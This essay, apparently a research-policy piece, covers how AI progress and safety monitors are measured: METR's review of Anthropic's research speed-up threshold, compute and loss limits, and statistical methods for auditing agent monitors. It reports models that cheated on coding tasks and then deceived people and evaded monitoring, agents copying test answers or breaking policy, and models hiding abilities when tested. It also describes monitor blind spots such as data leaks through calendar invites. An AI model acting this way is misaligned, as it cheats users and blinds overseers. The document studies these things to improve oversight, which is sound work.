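Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has different weaknesses. If AI made more of the high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

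### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private text continued: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the underlying figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

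Anthropic's wording is defensible. A threshold has to be set somewhere, Anthropic's best estimate was below it, and the company believed this estimate was more likely to overstate the speed-up than understate it. Similarly, a student who scores 59 when the pass mark is 60 has failed, even though nobody thinks the student knows much less than one who scored 60.

But the public statement also described the world, and that description was misleadingly firm because no available method can tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is more than forty times as wide as the gap between those numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR disagrees about the warning, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the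 threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's results as showing that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

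The announcement fits the policy, which applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. The two parties can therefore agree that the threshold applies while still disagreeing about the measurement. But an expectation needs different evidence from an observation. Anthropic would have to show that its past forecasts of progress were accurate, and outsiders would need to see those forecasts to check. In August, Anthropic put its speed-up at just under 2 and had better models on the way, so it could hardly have been confident that the figure would stay below 2. Whether it should have announced the threshold at that point depends on how far ahead the policy means by "expect".

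The faster progress is, the more harm a delay can do. Nearly three months passed between the risk report and the announcement. If progress was running at twice the old rate, Anthropic's models improved in that time as much as they used to in almost six months. A false alarm would also have done some harm, such as leading the company to adopt safeguards it did not yet need. Anthropic could decide before the next estimate comes in how to weigh a late alarm against a false one. It might act as soon as the confidence interval includes 2, which METR's already does, or only once the whole interval lies above 2, which METR's does not.

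## Training compute and loss as limits on AI development

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. Training compute and loss take far less work to obtain, because the software that trains a model records them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and loss is the model's average error in predicting text. Legislators already use compute to decide which models need extra safety work. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to set limits on their own development.

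### How to calculate them

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. A common estimate of the compute this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, that it uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. An imaginary model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor could check this against the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, they also perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵.

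To measure loss, the developer shows the model text that it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Over T tokens,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" the model gives "really" a probability of 1/2, then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

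After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as writing a program and the training process rewards success. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage.

### Compute thresholds in law

These are the thresholds that the EU adopted in 2024, California in 2025, and New York in a law that takes effect in January 2027:

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
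|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework |
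| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The imaginary model would be above the EU's threshold and below the other two.

The thresholds are a first filter for finding models that need closer examination, and exceeding one doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the EU's threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

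Compute is a practical threshold for regulation because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when there is no finished model to test. The EU uses this early knowledge by requiring developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Large runs are also hard to hide, since ten thousand chips running for ten weeks leave traces in purchase orders, cloud bills and electricity use. Wrongly flagging a harmless model does little damage, because its developer only has to do some testing and paperwork.

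Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. This mistake is more serious, and better training methods make it more common. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Capable models may already be falling below the thresholds. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Many used far less than 10²⁶, so some may also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

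The EU and California count compute used after pretraining toward their thresholds, so a company cannot escape them just by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, outsiders may find reinforcement learning compute harder to detect, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

Training compute excludes the compute spent when people use the model. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly 500 times as much compute as when it writes 100, and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is the same. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) criticised lawmakers for assuming that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. Caputo also thought pretraining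 might be reaching its limits. Later evidence points the other way, as Raschka argues from OpenAI's data, but the criticism about reasoning still applies.

### Pachocki's proposal

Loss captures some of the progress that compute misses, because a better method can lower loss without using more operations. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

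*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues for loss as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki thinks that most of the techniques that seem to give AI its separate skills only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, anyone who wants to follow AI progress should track how well models predict.

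Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports two further reasons for using perplexity. It has remained informative as models improve, while tests of particular skills quickly stop being useful. Certain levels of loss have also coincided with new abilities. Models began to reason productively in writing at a loss of about 0.91, the level GPT-4 reached. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

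In perplexity, that is a fall from about 2.5 to 2.2, which seems small for such a large change in what models can do. The size of a drop in loss doesn't translate directly into a gain in ability, so loss levels are useful only if somebody has already seen what models can do at each one.

Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits and commit not to pass each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a given milestone. Abu-Fadel points out that the proposal specifies no threshold or milestone, and that nobody has said who would check compliance. OpenAI published its own loss figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify helping them.

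### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, lists Kaplan's figures for seven models. The capability scores come from AECI, the index of many benchmarks that METR used in its assessment of Anthropic.

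| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This is construct underrepresentation, because loss omits a part of capability that has become very large.

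The same table offers some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score of the two. Loss may therefore track capability fairly well among models with similar training after pretraining. Pachocki could also answer that a limit should consider what a model might become. If a company gave GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as o3, the result might well be stronger than either model.

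A limit on loss that ruled out o3 but allowed GPT-4o, which scored 22 points lower on AECI, would have had to fall within the gap of about 0.002 between their losses. Companies use reinforcement learning heavily on mathematics and programming, which are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so AECI may exaggerate how much more capable the reasoning models are at other tasks. But it would have to exaggerate a great deal to account for the whole 22-point difference.

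According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also argues that a developer could game the measure at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. For instance, a company might leave one programming language out of pretraining, take the measurement on a test full of that language, and teach it to the model afterwards. Changing the format of the test text could work too. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though an unusual case, because the company cheats by making its model look worse at its basic task, which companies have had no reason to do until now. An inspector with secret test texts from many fields could make some of these tricks harder, but not all, since a company could still hold back part of its ordinary pretraining data until after the measurement.

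The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead even companies that report their loss honestly to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this with an Anthropic study from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations unlike their training.

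The mechanism is reactivity. In the crude model Risk = A + B, companies respond to a limit on A by increasing B, so total risk could rise while everyone obeys the rule. Kaplan has good evidence that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but the claim that a limit would shift companies towards it is a prediction, because no company has yet worked under one. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, so a limit might change their plans less than Kaplan fears.

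### Ranking one company's models over time

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and the test text comes from the company's own code. Testing every model on the same text removes a large source of irrelevant variance, so loss should be most trustworthy here.

Even so, the curve seems inconsistent with other measures of progress. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that there is little difference on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nobody who used both would call them about equally capable. From April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose nearly twice as fast as before, while loss hardly changed.

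In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Yet two capability indices show no such acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which loss would not capture because it measures one prediction at a time.

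OpenAI's history may also explain the steep part of the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, a web forum comment, gw (2026) suggests that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep part reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the explanation that alternatives need to improve on.

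Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower loss can be right less often, so small differences in loss need particular care. For example, suppose two models each predict ten tokens. Model A ranks the correct token first nine times, giving it a probability of 0.6 each time, but gives it only 0.0001 the tenth time. Its average loss is 1.38. Model B ranks the correct token first five times, also with a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.3 the other five times, when it ranks another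 token higher. Its average loss is 0.86. Model B has the lower loss but is right five times rather than nine, because loss heavily penalizes Model A's one confident mistake. A single mistake rarely matters in an average over millions of tokens, but the example shows why a loss gap of 0.002 is very weak evidence that one model is right more often than another.

Within one company, loss measures pretraining progress well, but it reliably indicates how capable the released models are only if everything after pretraining stays about the same.

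### Comparing companies

The evidence is weaker when the models come from different developers. oaoage reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so readers can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the loss values. Comparing the slopes also requires some caution, because very repetitive code leaves little room for improvement and a company that tests on it might seem to be progressing slowly.

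Differences in how models split text into tokens can reverse a ranking by loss per token, even when the text is identical. Suppose one company's model splits a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. A rival's model splits the same file into 200 tokens and has a loss of 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The rival's model predicted the file better but has the worse loss per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters gives losses of 0.20 and 0.19 per character, which rank the models correctly.

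Agreeing on which text to use is harder than making that correction. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English and code, so that researchers need not assume that perplexity on one kind of text predicts perplexity on others. A neutral body could keep a similarly varied collection secret and test every company's models on it. Companies would have to give that body access to models fresh from pretraining, which they normally keep private.

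### Setting a limit

A correct ranking is not enough to set a limit, because someone has to choose the number. The abilities that Pachocki associates with losses of 0.91 and 0.8 became apparent only after OpenAI's models had reached those levels. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was also advancing over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the progress in cybersecurity and mathematics came from lower loss. A regulator could extend the loss curve to 0.7, but would have little basis for predicting which abilities would appear there.

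Limits on compute can also take a different form from the thresholds in law. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. They set three requirements for defining which compute to restrict: restricting it must substantially slow progress, companies must not be able to escape the restriction by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts.

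Counting all of a company's compute would meet the requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety research and outside use of the models. They accept that their definition will include some harmless work, because leaving out work that speeds up AI would be worse. A cap like this avoids two of Kaplan's objections to loss, since it would cover reinforcement learning and give companies no reason to favour that over pretraining. But it would not limit efficiency gains, so a company that learned to do twice as much with each operation would move faster under the same cap.

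### What the two companies agree on

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) also describes perplexity as only part of the basis for those limits. Kaplan welcomes the release of data that companies rarely share, wants to work on common measures, and writes that AI must not improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. Both companies have now voluntarily published a loss curve.

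Kaplan would still track loss, along with models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability includes the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out. The ability to evade monitoring is most directly relevant to Pachocki's condition that companies be able to understand and monitor their models, although a model that recognises that it is being tested could hide some of that ability. The research speed-up is the hardest to measure, as METR's wide interval for Anthropic showed.

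凤凰网 reports that Kaplan sees these measures as compatible with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, for a period after training a new model, a company would not use internal models capable of advancing the frontier to develop stronger AI. The start date of that period is much easier to verify than a capability score, but someone would still have to judge which internal models the rule covers.

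## Testing a metric with known cases

Nobody knows a model's true capability, so Pachocki and Kaplan have to judge loss against other imperfect measures. A monitor that watches agents is easier to check in one respect, because testers can plant a known number of harmful actions, called seeded events, and count how many the monitor finds.

Seeding is one step in an audit that a small team could do on the manager's dashboard. The team starts by writing down what it wants to prove and finishes by reading the logs to learn what produced the number.

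### Write the claim and the result that would refute it

A company can't test the claim "our monitoring works" because it doesn't specify what would count as failure. The company could instead claim that its monitor flags at least 80% of an agent's attempts to send customer data to outsiders. Before collecting any data, it writes down that it will drop the claim if the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate falls entirely below 80%, and will call the claim unproven if the interval includes 80%.

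Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Batalis gives the example of a biology paper that finds less of a protein in treated cells and reports that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, the company has measured how often its monitor flags a leak, and it would need more evidence if the board were told that the monitor stops leaks.

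Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working within AI companies try to verify or falsify the developers' own safety claims. This gives developers a lot of influence over what the evaluators test. A company could pass a test for data leaks while its agents were deleting databases. Evaluators should therefore also list the serious harms that no claim covers.

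### Plant cases and count how many the monitor finds

The team writes 200 attempts to leak customer data, using invented customers and an outside address that it controls. Giving the monitor finished transcripts tests only the monitor, while having an agent make the attempts on the company's real systems also tests whether the log records them and whether they reach the monitor. The staff who handle alerts should not know which cases are planted, or they may take more care than usual.

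Suppose the monitor flags 180 of the 200. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but another 200 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the share flagged, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 85% to 93%. The whole interval is above 80%, so the result supports the claim. Had the team planted only 20 cases and the monitor flagged 18, the estimate would still be 90%, but the interval would run from 70% to 97% and the claim would be unproven.

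The interval is valid only if the 200 cases are independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the names and file types. If the team used ten templates with 20 versions each, the monitor may have flagged every version of nine templates and missed every version of the tenth. The team then effectively has ten cases, and the interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%.

To estimate the false-positive rate, the team also needs actions known to be harmless. Suppose people check 5,000 ordinary actions and judge them all harmless, and the monitor flags 50. The rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.76% to 1.32%. A few labelling mistakes can change this estimate substantially. If the checkers missed ten real leaks and the monitor flagged nine of them, nearly a fifth of the 50 supposed false alarms would be correct.

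Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently. That is enough to notice large improvements early in development, but too few to support most safety claims. The guide also warns that when a strong model makes many attempts at a task and fails them all, the task is usually broken. Similarly, if the monitor misses every email planted from one template, the team should check that those emails were sent before reporting a blind spot.

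A study of robots shows how much the choice of cases affects the result. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested software that checks a robot's actions before and during execution, using a simulated robot arm on a moving base. About half of 1,000 trials included an action that the robot had no permission to take. The software blocked 490 of these and let 17 through. The researchers also introduced problems after the robot had started moving, and the software detected 61.3% of them:

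| Problem during execution | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The action did not have the expected result | 75.8% |
| Too much speed | 73.5% |
| Too many retries | 69.7% |
| Too much force | 68.8% |
| Entering a forbidden zone | 50.3% |
| A person coming too close | 24.8% |

The overall sensitivity of 61.3% depends on the researchers' decision to introduce the six types of problem equally often. If half of the problems in a real workplace involved people coming too close, and the other five types were equally common, the same software would detect about 46% of problems. Anyone who reports a single sensitivity should also report the sensitivity for each type, especially when it is lowest for the most serious harm.

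### Correct the flag rate for detector error

Once the team has estimated the monitor's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, it can return to the flags from real work. Solving the flag-rate equation for the share of actions that are harmful gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

where a is the share of actions that the monitor flags. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise even if every action were harmless, and the denominator scales up what is left to allow for missed cases.

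The correction works well when harm is common. The table uses a sensitivity of 90% and an actual false-positive rate of 1%. The last two columns show the corrected estimates the team would get if it instead used either end of its interval for the false-positive rate.

| True share harmful | Flag rate | Estimate if f is put at 0.76% | Estimate if f is put at 1.32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
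| 1% | 1.89% | 1.27% | 0.64% |
| 0.1% | 1.089% | 0.37% | −0.26% |

In the last row, the team subtracts a false-positive rate of about 1% from a flag rate of about 1.1%, so a small error in the false-positive rate can be larger than the difference between the two. Out of a million actions, 1,000 were harmful, but the team's estimate could be anywhere from minus 2,600 to 3,700.

Planting more harmful cases would do little to reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the false-positive rate. To estimate a harm rate of 0.1% to within half its value, the team would need about 190,000 actions known to be harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the correction to AI models that grade other models, includes a method for choosing which cases to label to make the interval as short as possible.

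Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether titles that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected results were below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, raised the same problem with COVID-19 surveys. They added that the correction treats a test's accuracy as known exactly, when researchers have only estimated it.

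Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it measured how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, but it also gave confidence intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. If a company replaced a negative estimate with zero and left out the interval, its dashboard would show zero when the monitor's errors were too large to tell whether there had been any harm. Most readers would take the zero to mean that there had been none.

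The formula is undefined when s and f are equal, because the denominator is then zero. They were nearly equal in the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode.

A team can often get a more precise estimate by reading flagged actions. In the last row of the table, the monitor raises 10,890 flags per million actions, and about 8% of them are correct. If people read a random 400 flags, they should find about 33 real cases. They can then multiply the share of real cases by the total number of flags and divide by the monitor's sensitivity, which gives roughly 700 to 1,400 harmful actions per million. This takes a few days and gives a far narrower range than the correction, provided that the readers can recognise harm.

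Both methods rely on the sensitivity staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that anyone who reuses a judge's error rates for a new model assumes the judge is equally accurate on that model's output. A new agent may word its requests differently or leak data by a different route, so the team should plant cases again whenever the company changes the model.

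### Estimate what two detectors both missed

Seeding measures how well a monitor finds harms that the team invented. The team can estimate how many real harms the monitor misses by comparing its findings with those of a second detector. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one detector finds 60 real data leaks in a month, another finds 50, and 30 leaks are on both lists. The first detector found 30 of the second detector's 50, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all leaks, its own 60 must come from a total of 100:

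total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different leaks (60 + 50 − 30), leaving about 20 that neither detector found. Chance alone could put the total between about 84 and 115.

This works only if the team first checks that every reported leak is real. If 20 of the first detector's 60 leaks were false alarms that the second did not share, the estimated total would fall to 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67.

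The calculation also assumes that when one detector finds a leak, the other is no more likely to find that leak than any other. Detectors that miss the same kinds of leaks break this assumption. Suppose both detectors read only emails, and agents leaked data another 100 times through calendar invitations. The lists would still contain 60 and 50 leaks, with 30 in common, so the estimate would remain 100. But the true total would be 200, and the detectors would have missed 120 leaks rather than the estimated 20.

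This can happen even when no type of leak escapes both detectors entirely. If both find most obvious leaks but few subtle ones, the second detector's list consists mostly of obvious leaks. The first detector finds most of the leaks on that list, so the team overestimates how well it finds leaks in general. Detectors that specialise can cause the opposite error. If one searches emails and the other searches file transfers, few leaks appear on both lists, and the estimated total number of leaks is too high.

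The seeded cases can partly check whether the two detectors miss the same leaks. If each detector misses 20 of the 200 cases and their misses are unrelated, about two of those misses should overlap. If 15 overlap, the detectors share a blind spot, and the team should treat its estimate of real leaks as a minimum. This check cannot find a blind spot that the team also has, because nobody would have planted a case there.

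Anthropic has published one half of such a comparison. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Like the 30 out of 50 in the example, the 78% is a share of what another detector found, not of all misuse. Self-assessment also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is good evidence that the detectors miss somewhat different cases. But a user who fools Claude into thinking that a request is innocent may fool its self-assessment too. An estimate of the total would be more reliable if the second list came from a very different source, such as reports by victims.

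### Treat zero incidents as an upper bound

Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no serious incident. The rate of incidents may still be above zero. If each trial has a chance p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation with more than a few dozen trials. An agent that does a million similar tasks a month could cause 1,000 serious incidents a month and still have a 5% chance of passing this test. In the robot study, the software wrongly blocked none of 493 permitted actions, so the upper bound on its rate of wrongly blocking permitted actions is about 0.6%. Qin and colleagues attribute the zero to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation,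 and expect the software to wrongly block some actions in real use.

Trials of AI agents are rarely independent. The 3,000 trials might consist of 100 scenarios that the team ran 30 times each. If the scenario completely determines whether the agent causes an incident, the repeats add nothing, and the upper bound is 3 / 100, or 3%. Usually the repeats add something. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that they are worth is

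n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 770, and the bound rises to 0.4%.

A team that has seen no incidents cannot estimate the correlation ρ from its trials, because every trial had the same result. It could estimate ρ from milder failures, such as requests for files the agent did not need, but serious failures may cluster more or less than mild ones. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs, but this does not help if no scenario includes the condition that triggers the harm, such as an angry customer or a nearly full disk.

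The bound also assumes that the team would have noticed any incident. If its detector finds 90% of incidents, the bound becomes 3 / (3,000 × 0.9), or 0.11%, and if it finds 10%, the bound is 1%. A detector that never fires, like the blank-screen check, gives no bound.

### Read the logs, including those that nothing flagged

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators cannot know what a score means until they have examined how agents got it. They collected cases, many of them from other organisations' evaluations, in which the logs changed the interpretation of a result:

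| What the result suggested | What evaluators found in the logs |
|---|---|
| Web agents were good at researching factual questions | Some had found the test's own data online and copied the answers |
| Coding agents could fix bugs in real software | Some had looked up the later fix in the project's history |
| Models lacked the skill for some hacking tasks | Some had refused or stopped trying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 did relatively badly at reproducing scientific results | The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which understated its accuracy by 17% |
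| Web agents had completed their tasks successfully | Nearly 40% of the successes involved breaking a policy |

They then examined a test called τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They treated tasks as suspicious if almost every agent failed them or if stronger models did relatively badly on them. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

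The doubling may be a slight overestimate. The AI judges that helped with the search were instructed to consider only failed runs, so they could not find faults that let agents pass undeservedly. Removing mainly the faults that hurt agents will raise their scores. A team auditing a monitor would make the same mistake if it read only the flagged actions, because it would find false alarms but no misses.

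A team at Amazon had independently searched the same test for faulty tasks and found 24, of which 20 were also among the 25. The two-detector formula gives an estimate of 30 faulty tasks in total, one more than the 29 on the combined list. This is encouraging, although the two lists may differ partly because the teams defined faults differently. The AI judges were less precise. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and flagged nine others. Models with this record can select logs for people to read, but people should decide which tasks are faulty.

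Logs also contain evidence about safety that no score reflects. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the corrected test, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade.

Kirgis and colleagues defend reading logs, even though someone then has to check the readers. They argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely often teaches more than running the test again. This seems right for finding out why a number is wrong. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires more care, and for this they recommend checking the labels against human judgments on logs that were not used to write the labelling instructions.

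For the company's monitor, the team should read a random sample of unflagged actions as well as flagged ones. If it reads 300 unflagged actions and finds no leak, the upper bound on the share of leaks among them is 1%, which is much too high to reassure. The sample is still useful because it can reveal missing records. If the log omits the user's instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether an agent that emailed a customer list was leaking it or following instructions.

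The team can find more misses by choosing logs where trouble is likely, such as everything an agent did in the ten minutes after a block. The team cannot estimate an overall rate from these logs, but even one calendar invitation full of customer details would reveal a gap in the controls. Anthropic discovered the three hacking incidents in its evaluations by searching old transcripts, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

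### When seeded cases do not resemble real ones

The main objection to testing with known cases is that a monitor may catch 90% of the leaks its own company invented for the test but far fewer real ones. The testers usually know how the monitor works and share its designers' ideas about what a leak looks like.

Qin and colleagues accept that this limits their robot study. They planted the violations artificially, so their results may not cover new kinds of failure or cases in which the policy itself is unclear. They ran the study entirely in simulation. The results also depend heavily on the probability that the software detects a problem during execution, which the researchers fixed for each environment. When they varied this probability from 0 to 1, the share detected rose from 0% to 96.4%. Their figure of 61.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often a real robot's sensors would detect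 a person. They also simulated human approval by drawing decisions at random, so the software's perfect record of blocking unapproved requests is evidence about the gate but not about the judgment of the people who operate it.

Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It asks evaluators to consider unintended harm as well as harm that a user requests, and gives the example of someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A set of 200 planted leaks should therefore include honest mistakes, such as an agent attaching the wrong spreadsheet to an email, as well as deliberate theft. The guide also treats the severity of harm as part of what a safety evaluation measures. A score of 180 leaks caught out of 200 counts the leak of one address the same as the leak of the whole customer database, so the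 team should report what was in the 20 that got through.

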